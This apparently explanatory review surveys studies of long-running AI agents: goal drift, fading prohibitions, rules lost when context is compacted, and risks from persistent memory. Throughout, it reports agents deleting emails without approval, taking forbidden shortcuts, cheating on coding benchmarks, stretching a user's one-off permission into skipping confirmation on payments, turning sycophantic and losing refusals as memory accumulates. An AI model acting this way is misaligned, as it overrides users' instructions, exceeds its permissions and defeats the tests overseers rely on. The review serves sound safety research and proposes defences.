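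In the hardest version, the agent first had to pursue profits as a means to its environmental goal, then recognize when to switch back. Meanwhile, it received emails and news articles in favor of staying with profits. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs across the versions with and without this pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares after the switch and only occasionally failed to sell those it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o fell in between.

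The wording of the goal could matter more than the length of the session. In a version with 30 steps of pressure and no switch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9 for drift when the prompt simply told them to maximize profits. Adding that this was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions greatly reduced the drift.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether length itself caused the drift. They replaced the first phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, but Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell. When they instead kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text, the agents drifted more as the number of these replies grew. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as self-conditioning makes them repeat earlier errors. However, most of the correlations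 behind this second result were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under 30 steps of pressure, all the newer models kept to their profit goal apart from minor fluctuations, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model the full history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had abandoned the profit goal, then had the new model continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mostly kept pursuing the wrong goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognized the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered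 consistently.

In another test, the models inherited a history in which the goal changed after 32 steps and GPT-4o mini failed to act on the change. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within 10 steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the shares that the previous agent had bought. Drift was weaker with a 16-step history.

A stronger model may continue the behaviour it finds in the context, so switching to one is not the same as a reset. Clearing the context would remove that influence, but the portfolio would still hold the wrong shares.

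These results also don't give a safe number of steps for other kinds of work. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, most of the same models recovered after inheriting a bad history. Menon and colleagues think the most likely reason is that sorting a queue offers fewer choices than managing a portfolio. The newest models they tested also date from late 2025. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at keeping the original request and its constraints when a user adds new ones, but its announcement gives no failure rates or context lengths.

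### Prohibitions and refusals

An agent can also stop following a standing instruction that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models. In the second turn, the agent read a policy file with eight rules about the form of its answers. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

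The main result comes from Mistral Large 3. Each figure below is the share of 30 sessions in which its report followed the rule.

| Turn | Include the incident number | No bullet points | No code blocks | No headers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 33% | 77% | 93% |
| 25 | 100% | 20% | 53% | 87% |

The data support only a narrower version of Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade and requirements persist. Mistral Large 3 followed its two remaining prohibitions, on the word "however" and on writing in the first person, in at least 90% of sessions at every length. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but the model also often left out a required marker at the end of its answers. Nemotron 120B followed its requirements more often in later turns than at turn 5. Gemma 4 31B broke none of the rules in 178 ordinary sessions.

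The other models' overall results don't show a common trend either. Claude Sonnet 4 broke at least one of the eight rules in 16% of sessions at turn 5 and 27% at turn 25, while GPT-4.1 went from 10% to 3%. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every session at every length.

It is also unclear whether tokens or turns caused the decline. In a statistical analysis across the models, the number of tokens predicted failures but the number of turns did not. However, Gamage also ran every session with descriptions of 20 extra tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. This lowered Mistral Large 3's compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but made no consistent difference from turn 10 onwards. In two other models, neutral descriptions of similar length had much less effect than realistic ones, or none, so the content of the extra text seems to matter more than its length.

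Repetition may explain part of the pattern. Once an agent has used bullet points in one answer, it can copy them in later ones, and an incident number that appears in every answer is equally easy to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this copying from a loss of attention to the policy file. Artificial histories like those in the running-sum experiments could separate the two.

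Gamage proposes limiting sessions to a "Safe Turn Depth", the point at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. For Mistral Large 3 and a ban on bullet points, this is 10.6 turns, or about 15,000 tokens, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 16.7 turns. The name is misleading, because at that depth the agent already breaks the rule half the time. For a ban on deleting customer data, even 99% compliance might be too low. Gamage also recommends repeating prohibitions at regular intervals. This is easy to do and could plausibly work, but none of the three versions of the experiment tested it. Whether compliance with a serious prohibition would fall as quickly as compliance with a ban on bullet points is also untested.

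Unlike restraints set by a rule in the context, refusals of harmful requests come largely from training. In the AgentHarm experiment, Hadeliya and colleagues found that random padding could raise or lower refusal rates, depending on the model. GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell as the context grew. The paper's abstract gives its rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10%, but the main text says that it halved, which would mean about 40%. GPT-5 refused most harmful requests at every length tested.

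A higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean that an agent is safer. GPT-4.1-nano was also failing harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but it had also lost most of its ability to carry out a task. The most dangerous model would refuse less in a long context while staying competent, so a test has to measure refusals and competence at the same context length.

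### An absolute count, measured for each model and task

The accuracy results favour capping context at a fixed number of tokens rather than a share of the window, but that number has to come from testing each model on the kind of work it will do. GPT-6 Astra's needle scores give no reason to cap simple lookups below 512,000 tokens. Mythos 5's search scores suggest a lower cap for work that combines many facts. Grok 4 Fast would have needed a cap of about 50,000 tokens even for easy tasks.

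A token limit is harder to justify when the concern is conduct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its goal under pressure for more than 90,000 tokens, while Mistral Large 3 was breaking a formatting rule most of the time at well under 35,000. A cap low enough to protect that rule would prevent most agent work and still not guarantee compliance, since Mistral Large 3 broke the rule in 27% of reports at turn 5. Repeating the rule, or having the harness block the forbidden action, addresses the problem more directly.

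The content of an agent's context is often a better reason for a reset than its length. An agent that has broken a rule several times, or taken over from one that did, may need a fresh context at 20,000 tokens. An agent with a clean and relevant history may be trustworthy at 300,000 tokens, provided someone has tested the model at that length.

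## Experiments on what is lost when the context is summarised

Compaction gets rid of old errors and distractors, but it can also get rid of standing instructions that the user gave only once.

### One compaction, step by step

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) says compaction is usually triggered when the context window is 90–95% full, but *Slipstream* (2026) notes that agent systems often compact well before the window is full, to avoid context rot.

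*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) divides the context at the moment of summarisation into a fixed prompt P, the previous summary M, the history H since that summary, and the latest step R. A model reads all four and writes a new summary, M′, and the agent continues from P + M′ + R, without H. Summarising doesn't remove a rule in P, but harnesses differ in what they put there. Some include the user's first message. The harness that Salle and colleagues used keeps only the system prompt, so a rule in the first message is lost unless every summary includes it.

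*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. A reported case of an agent deleting a user's emails prompted the experiment. The researchers asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, with phrases such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion.

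The agent deleted nothing before the compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In one of them, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. The agent deleted emails in 37% of sessions where the summary omitted the rule and 8% of sessions where it included the rule. These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions continue from only 20 different summaries.

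### Why summaries leave rules out

A summary is meant to let the agent continue its task, which the agent can do even if the summary omits what it must not do. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people naturally describe progress in positive terms: what is done, what remains and what comes next. For example, "The service is down and a working earlier version is available" sounds complete even if it omits the instruction to wait for the release owner's approval before restoring that version.

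Training may not correct this. *RECAP* (2026) explains that when developers train an agent together with its compaction, the final reward is based on the whole run and gives only indirect feedback on each summary. If the reward doesn't penalise broken rules, training does little to teach the model to preserve rules in its summaries.

Many harnesses do instruct the model to include rules in its summary. Min and Chen collected 29 published compaction prompts and found that 21 request decisions or next steps and 18 clearly request the user's goals or constraints. In tests on long chats, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every lasting constraint, but most rules were still lost. The share that survived rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3-30B.

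Lack of space is part of the problem. In the same study, summaries stayed about the same length however long the conversation was, so conversations of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average. In conversations with many tool calls, the best open model kept about 90% of rules when it summarized 10,000 tokens, but 36% when it summarized 100,000. At 100,000 tokens, that model kept more rules from the end of the conversation (80%) than from the beginning (36%), where users tend to put standing instructions.

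A summary can also change an instruction. Min and Chen describe a user who asked an agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed the next step as sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. This harness kept the first message, so the original request was still in the context. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific line of the summary, and in 15 runs that line had changed the meaning of the task. Keeping the original instruction in the context therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it instead of a later, incorrect summary.

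### Stable scores and missing rules

Salle and colleagues tested how much compaction matters in jobs that take hours. They used the OpenCode harness and three sets of tasks: reproducing the results of a research paper (PaperBench), rebuilding an existing program without its source code (ProgramBench) and training a small language model (PostTrainBench). They set the compaction threshold at various values between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Lower thresholds caused many more compactions.

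Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.4's scores did not decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also has a million-token window, rarely compacted, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of compaction. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards, but its ProgramBench scores hardly changed. The experiment was small, with three papers and two runs per setting, and it did not test the million-token models near the limits of their windows.

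The scores may have held up because the agents' work was on disk. After a compaction, an agent can reopen its code, but it can't recover a rule that was only in the conversation if the summary leaves it out. ProgramBench has three such rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had another model check whether each summary included these rules.

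| Model | Compactions per run, 160,000-token threshold | Compactions per run, 380,000-token threshold | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 2.0 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 0.8 | 2.73 | 80% |

Although the summarization prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, an average of 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the last, and *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that after a compaction the shortened context is the only record of the past for both the agent and later compactions. A lost rule returns only if the harness or the user states it again.

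The losses didn't build up at a constant rate, though. The first summary kept 69% of the rules. If each later summary had kept 69% of the remaining rules, about 3% would have been left by the tenth, but 36% were. Some models and runs keep losing rules while others preserve them. The GPT models also compact more often than Opus 4.6, so they probably supply most of the late summaries, which may make the average for those summaries look worse.

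Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions between users and Claude Code. Of the 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, 81% were preserved in the next summary. The summaries lost only 6% of feature requirements, such as what a button should do, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change. When a second, stricter model judged the summaries, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but feature requirements still survived best.

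### Whether missing rules lead to violations

A missing rule does no harm if the agent would have obeyed it anyway. Salle and colleagues say in their main text that agents began cheating on ProgramBench before the first compaction, so lost rules can't have started it. Their appendix supports this for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs. But GPT-5.4 did so in only one of its 11 cheating runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of its ten. In most of these two models' cheating runs, the first rule broken was one that a summary had already omitted. This is only weak evidence that the omissions caused the cheating, because the two models' summaries omitted most of the rules nearly every time.

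A better comparison uses only runs with no cheating before the first compaction. After each compaction, Salle and colleagues recorded whether each rule was in the summary and whether the agent broke it before the next compaction. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules missing from the summary (23 of 3,940 cases) and 0.3% of those still in it (3 of 1,040). In the real coding sessions, they broke 29% of missing constraints and 19% of preserved ones, counting only constraints that became relevant again. Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could be due to chance.

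The link is much clearer in experiments that give the agent an immediate reason to break the rule. In a typical task from *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), an agent is told not to email anyone outside the company, does some unrelated work, and is then asked to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Chen ran nine tasks like this on seven models and used a program to check the agent's final action. There were seven conditions with 189 episodes each, for a total of 1,323. Agents never broke the rule when it was in full view, but they broke it in 30% of episodes after one compaction. When there was no rule at all, they took the prohibited action in 47% of episodes.

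The increase was 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Training already makes models refuse to break many of those norms. Company rules are therefore most at risk, because a model gets them only from its context.

Chen also separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of a long context. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary without the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero.

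The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules 7% of the time when working from its own summaries, but 53% of the time when working from DeepSeek's. An operator who uses a different model for summaries therefore has to test the two models together. Salle and colleagues found the same for task scores. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6's score hardly changed.

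Ying and colleagues controlled what the summary contained. Their agents worked in simulated company systems, on tasks such as restoring a failed service or buying from a supplier. Each task could be finished in a permitted way, but at some point a forbidden shortcut also became available. The figures below come from four kinds of task and five models, with 100 runs per condition.

| What the agent could see | Runs with a forbidden action |
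|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary that kept the rules | 0% |
| Summary that omitted the rules | 87% |

The experimenters removed the rules on purpose, so the 87% does not measure how often real summaries omit them. The four kinds of task were also among those with the most violations. Across all ten kinds in that part of the study, agents took a forbidden action in 62% of runs when the rules were missing and in none when they were present. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer models, matched the 62% average, so it often failed to guess that it should ask first.

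Agents sometimes broke the rules even when they could see them. In an earlier part of the study, with six other kinds of task, agents took the forbidden action in 9% of runs with the rules in view and 55% without them. When no forbidden action was available, the rate was zero whether or not the rules were present.

### Why the survival rates differ so much

Wang and colleagues report that only 17% of constraints survive compaction. Salle and colleagues found a figure of 81% in real coding sessions, but the two figures measure very different things.

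| Experiment | Summary written by | Rules still present |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, rules added to 100,000-token conversations | three open models | 0–36% |
| Wang and colleagues, rules added to 220,000-token conversations | GPT-5.4-mini | 7–98% |
| Chen, summaries of 15 to 300 words | several models | 23–88% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench rules | GPT-5.3-Codex | 9% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench rules | GPT-5.4 | 41% |
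| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | models in Claude Code | 81% |

The 17% is an average across eight ways of shortening the context and three kinds of conversation. Two of the eight don't use a language model to write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual words. Both lost almost every rule. Without these two methods, the average is 23%. For GPT-5.4-mini alone, it is 50%.

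Even one model's results depend heavily on the prompt and the conversation. In long research sessions, GPT-5.4-mini preserved 26% of rules with Anthropic's default prompt and 98% with a prompt that has a separate heading for constraints. In long chats, it preserved 28% with the default prompt and 7% with the other. Wang and colleagues built those chats by joining separate conversations, typically more than a hundred for a 100,000-token chat, so a rule from the first one may have looked irrelevant by the end. Real sessions are usually more coherent, but the researchers also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no method preserved more than 29% of them.

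The kind of instruction also affects how much is lost. More than a third of the constraints in the real coding sessions were feature requirements, which are part of the task itself. Excluding them raises the loss from 19% to about 26%. The judges also applied a looser standard to the coding sessions, counting a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, whereas a ProgramBench rule had to appear explicitly. They judged the coding sessions on a single compaction, while many ProgramBench summaries came late in a long series of compactions.

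Violation rates vary even more than survival rates because they also depend on what the agent does next. The violation rate is the chance that the summary omits a rule multiplied by the chance that the agent then breaks it. In 81 of Chen's episodes that three models rechecked, the rule was missing 78% of the time, and agents then broke it 40% of the time, which gives 31%. In the ProgramBench comparison, a similar 79% of rules were missing, but agents broke only 0.6% of those before the next compaction, which gives about 0.5%. Chen's agents always received a request that would break the rule, while an agent rebuilding a program may have no reason to go online for hours. Companies therefore have most reason to worry about lost rules when the forbidden action is also the easiest way to finish the job.

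### Putting the rules back

A harness can avoid the problem by storing rules outside the part of the context that it summarizes. Chen gave agents the same company rules in different places and then compacted the context. Violations didn't increase when the rules were in a system message that the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when the rules were in a user instruction, 45 when they were in a memory entry and 33 when they came from a tool.

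Chen's remedy for the other three is to copy the rule back word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. It also didn't make the agents too cautious. In a separate test of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, they completed 99% with the restored rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full context.

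To identify the rules, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting rule to a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90–95% of the rules across the three kinds of conversation. The method as they describe it only adds rules, so a harness would also need a way to remove a rule such as "don't act until I tell you to" once the user has given permission. The list also can't include rules that nobody has stated outright.

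Claude Code's separate file of lasting rules already works this way, but rules that apply only to certain folders or file types do not. Anthropic explains that these load into the ordinary message history when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction summarizes them away with everything else. A developer who wants such a rule to persist has to move it to the main file or remove the restriction.

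Restating a rule once may not be enough for a long session. In the inbox experiment, repeating "don't act until I tell you to" right after the compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. In some of those 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval, or asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time. The inbox agent may have done worse than Chen's agents because it could continue for hundreds of turns, while they took a single action right after seeing the rule.

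Avoiding compaction doesn't fully solve the problem either, because models can stop following prohibitions that are still in their context. Wang and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b in conversations of 100,000 tokens, using six rules and letting the model respond freely.

| What the model received | Responses that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, no rule | 28% |
| Full conversation, rule at the start | 73% |
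| Summary of that conversation | 32% |
| Summary, with the rule added at the end | 99.7% |

Compaction followed by a reminder of the rules worked better than leaving the full conversation uncompacted. For this model, regular compaction with a reminder each time could be safer than a long session in which the user stated the rules once at the start.

### Counting compactions

These results suggest that an operating envelope should track compactions as well as hours or steps. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run with one threshold and twice with another. A limit on session length would not distinguish those runs, although the model had many more chances to lose a rule with the first threshold. Chen found that violations rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds. Salle and colleagues gave a score of zero to every run that broke a rule, and average scores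 also fell as the number of compactions rose. However, runs with more compactions were also longer, and few runs broke a rule.

A low threshold gives the model less to summarize each time, which helps rules survive, but it also means summarizing more often. It is still unclear which effect is larger over a whole session, because Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions.

A cap on the number of compactions would also need to differ by model. Claude Opus 4.6 never lost all three ProgramBench rules in a summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost all three in most summaries. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so their results can't be used to set a cap for the strongest models of late 2026.

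Checking whether the rules are still in the context is more direct than counting compactions. After each compaction, a harness can compare the new context with a stored list of rules, restore any that are missing, and pause if it can't. An agent that passes this check after its twentieth compaction may be safer than one that lost a crucial prohibition in its first. The check is harder when the model's provider compacts the conversation into its own format, which Inspect, the testing software from UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), calls native compaction. If the operator can't read that format, the harness can still add the full list of rules after every compaction.

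## Studies of memory carried from one session to the next

A reset leaves persistent memory in place, so a new session can load notes that bring back outdated facts, mistakes and habits the reset was meant to remove.

### How persistent memory works

In *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, a newsletter article sponsored by a company that sells agent memory, Bronsdon (2026) describes four steps for carrying memory between sessions. The software around the model retains part of a session, recalls what seems relevant to a new task, gives it to the model for reuse, and refines the store by updating, merging or retiring entries. When a chatbot "remembers" that a user is vegetarian, the software has saved that fact and adds it to each new conversation.

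Systems differ in what they save and who writes it. Some agents, such as OpenClaw, read and edit their own notes in plain text files, and a user with access to the files can correct the notes. Services such as Mem0, Zep and MemOS use a language model to extract short statements from each conversation, then insert the relevant ones into later prompts. Other systems store whole records of past tasks and retrieve those most similar to a new task, or turn the records into general rules.

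Memory can also change between sessions. Bronsdon reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced "dreaming," a background process that reviews and rewrites an agent's memories. Several people or agents may also share one memory, so an entry from one user's session can affect another's.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains why this weakens safety testing. If an agent forgets everything after each task, a tester can consider one task at a time and mainly needs to check that the prompt is clean and the tools are properly authorised. If stored information can influence or authorise later actions, the agent may behave differently in two sessions with the same model, harness and prompt, so a test with an empty memory covers only agents whose memory is empty.

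### Facts that have changed

Two weeks after Bronsdon first gave an agent persistent memory, the agent reported that a vendor approval was still pending, although Bronsdon had cleared it a week earlier.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested whether outdated entries like this can make having memory worse than having none. In their main simulation, an agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks and could store what had worked. Partway through, a hidden setting changed and the tool that used to work began to fail. They ran the simulation 50 times for each type of memory.

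| Type of memory | Success rate after the change |
|---|---|
| Keeps every entry active (append-only) | 21.0% |
| Replaces an entry when a new success occurs | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clears the memory after detecting failures | 79.6% |
| Withdraws entries that new evidence contradicts (TEPA) | 95.0% |

Append-only memory worked well until the setting changed. After that, replacing old entries with new successes didn't help, because the agent kept choosing the old tool and so had few new successes to store.

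TEPA instead estimates an entry's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s is the number of later results that support the entry and f the number that contradict it. It withdraws the entry if this estimate falls below 0.3. An entry with 20 supporting results would need 49 contradicting ones before it was withdrawn, so a second rule, based only on recent results, withdraws it much sooner.

A fixed program, not a language model, made the choices in this simulation, so the figures show how outdated entries affect an agent that relies on them, but not how often real models rely on them. According to Zhou and colleagues, memory does more harm than good if ξη is greater than b, where ξ is the probability that an outdated entry comes up, η is the probability that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit from entries that are still correct. If outdated entries come up in 40% of tasks and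 the agent follows half of them, the correct entries have to raise its success rate by more than 20 percentage points for memory to help overall.

Language models have trouble with outdated memories. In another part of the study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It was right 58.3% of the time when the memory kept both old and new values, and 89.0% of the time when new values replaced old ones.

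An old fact is harder to replace when a new one only implies that it is wrong. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 such scenarios. The models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question and struggled to recognise when one change made related memories invalid. For instance, a user who mentions moving to another city probably has a new commute too.

An agent can rely on an outdated memory even when the current fact is in its context. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an email agent that received a corrected postcode in the current thread but replied with the old one from its memory.

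### Copied mistakes

An agent that reuses past work can repeat the errors in it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, whether or not the stored output was correct. They call this experience-following. It is similar to self-conditioning within a session, except that the mistake persists after a reset.

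One of the agents studied, running mostly on the older model GPT-4o-mini, wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It started with 100 examples, worked through 2,392 tasks and retrieved four past examples for each.

| What the agent added to its memory | Accuracy | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 100 |
| Every task | 13.0% | 2,411 |
| Tasks that a language model judged correct | 31.4% | 1,881 |
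| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| Tasks that matched the known answer, with regular deletion | 42.9% | 248 |

The last two methods relied on known answers, which an agent at work would rarely have. A weaker reviewer can make an agent perform worse. A driving agent succeeded 37.0% of the time when it stored only what a language model approved, compared with 40.5% when it added nothing to memory. For an agent that detected network attacks, the choice of what to add made little difference.

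Deleting a bad rule may not remove its influence either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule can affect an agent's actions, which then enter its memory as records of past tasks. The agent may later derive the same rule from those records, even after someone has deleted the original. Wang and colleagues found statistical associations consistent with this cycle, but these don't prove that it caused the errors.

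They also tested a way to weaken the cycle. The agent kept its raw records, derived guidance from them for the current task when useful, and then discarded the guidance. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of simulated household tasks with this method, compared with 26.7% when it stored the guidance for later. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next gained much less, rising from 92.7% to 96.0%.

### Agreement with the user

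Memory can also make a model too ready to agree with its user, which researchers call sycophancy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions that it got right without any history. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

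| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The main problem seems to be that extraction keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's correction. In a further test, Mem0's results on moral questions were almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). But if the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%. Accurate memories were just as influential. When the user's stored belief was right, models corrected their answers to 72–87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong.

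Real users' histories had a similar effect on some models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked several models for advice about personal conflicts. Adding a memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

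Memory can also have the opposite effect, making a model too critical. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users complained that earlier feedback had missed their errors. After saving notes about these complaints, Claude Opus 4.7 found non-existent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

### Permission that spreads

Liang and colleagues also tested whether harmless requests could lead to dangerous actions later. In the first session, the agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user said it didn't need to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note about this. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a high-stakes task, such as a large payment, where the agent should have asked the user or checked something before acting.

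Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the set of tasks. Notes from coding chores had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

Part of the problem was how the agents wrote their notes. A judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. For example, "Go ahead, no need to check with me" could become a general rule against asking for confirmation. Better notes would not fully solve this, because agents also over-applied raw transcripts of the first session. Those transcripts raised the rate of unsafe actions to 10–60%.

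Newer models are not consistently safer. In another experiment, agents saved notes while correctly updating outdated software tests, then faced coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. With the notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's barely changed. But after saving notes about users who wanted tougher feedback, Fable 5 wrongly criticised more than half of the sound arguments it was given.

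### Learning the wrong lesson from experience

Misevolution is an unintended change for the worse in an agent that learns from its own experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect coding strategies over three rounds of ordinary software tasks. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

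An agent's safety can decline suddenly. In one simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. This was a single example with an older model, but it shows that one memory entry can matter more than dozens of others.

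Al-Tawaha and colleagues looked for a more gradual effect. An email agent committed more violations, such as revealing private information, as it worked through 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron. An agent with no memory did too, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. To separate the effect of memory from that of the emails, the researchers saved copies of the memory at different points and gave the agent the same test requests with each copy. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent behaved safely without memory and the unsafe content came from a stored entry.

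These violations tended to increase as the memory grew, both in office assistants and in agents that keep notes in files. Changing the order of the earlier interactions made little difference, so the memory's contents seem to have mattered more than when they were added. The reported results mainly cover requests that had caused trouble in a trial run, so the rates don't show how common such violations are in practice.

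### Untrusted content stored as fact

While an agent is reading a web page, its context shows that the claims come from that page. If the agent saves a claim without its source, it may treat the claim in a later session as something it established itself.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories that mixed correct entries with misleading ones, including records of tasks in which a tool had returned unreliable or sensitive information. On questions about subjects such as health and finance, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers 76.9% of the time in the first round. A safety instruction reduced this to 49.1%, and adding a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 20.4%. But in tasks that required other tools, the same two measures only reduced the rate from 77.1% to 69.5%. Every case included misleading entries, so these figures don't measure how often memories become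 contaminated.

### What memory adds

Despite these risks, memory often improves an agent's performance. Wang and colleagues tested three open models on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments. The agents learned from training tasks over ten rounds, then attempted new tasks. The averages below weight each combination of model and task equally.

| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
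|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct, a standard agent without memory) | 40.6% |
| Derived rules only | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

A company that banned memory would give up these gains, but memory did not help in every case. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 29.3% of the time without memory and 7.2% with ExpeL, an established method that stores rules.

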